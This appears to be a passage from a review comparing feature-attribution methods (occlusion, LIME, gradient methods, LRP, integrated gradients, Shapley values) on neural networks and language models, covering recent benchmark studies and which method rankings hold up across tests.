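Newer tests often omit at least one family. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares occlusion, LIME and two gradient methods on six language models, but it uses only seven prompts and omits LRP. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to real mistakes by open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, including mistakes on agent tasks with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. They used it to explain why a model preferred its first wrong token to one that would have led to a correct answer. They found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, and the attributions were informative in only some of these cases.

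*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) covers all three approaches on models as large as Llama 3.1 8B, but it scores internal components rather than the words of a prompt. It compares activation patching, which resembles occlusion, with integrated gradients, AttnLRP and several methods that learn which components to keep. The test keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others' activations with those from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

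The paper's own method, which learns a ranking by gradient descent, beat all the others. It has an advantage because it is trained to keep the model's original behaviour with only some components intact, which is close to what the test measures. The paper also points out a flaw in the benchmark's score. A circuit that exactly preserves the model's original preference for the right answer scores 1, but a partial circuit can prefer that answer more strongly than the full model does and score far above 1. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit behaves more like the original model. On the benchmark's hidden test, the paper's method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

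Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of computation in models with trillions of parameters, and it is unclear whether the scores should describe tokens, phrases or whole documents.

### Which rankings recur

On inputs with many features, LRP is fastest and occlusion is usually slowest. This is the most dependable ranking, and it should also hold for new models because it follows from the number of passes each method needs. Across comparisons, LRP-0 also stays close to gradient times input, as the mathematics of ReLU networks requires. Integrated gradients and Shapley values usually agree when they share a baseline, unless features interact strongly.

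The most faithful family varies from test to test. LRP's rank depends on its propagation rule. Favouring positive contributions helped with grids of photographs but hurt with temperature maps. The rank of integrated gradients depends on the baseline and the layer, and the rank of occlusion depends on the patch size and the replacement value.

Tests with known answers can't show which method is best in general, because researchers know the answer only when the system is simple. Such systems include the shapes in XAI-TRIS, the sums of separate functions that Krell and colleagues used, the three Lorenz equations and a network cut into four independent parts. These tests can expose definite mistakes, but a method that passes may still fail on a large network with many interacting, correlated inputs. The reversal in rankings between GPT-2 and Llama shows that a ranking may not carry over even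 between similar models.

Bommer and colleagues recommend deciding which properties matter for a task and then scoring several methods on the network in question. For their fully connected network they chose LRP-0, which they could have computed with only gradient access.
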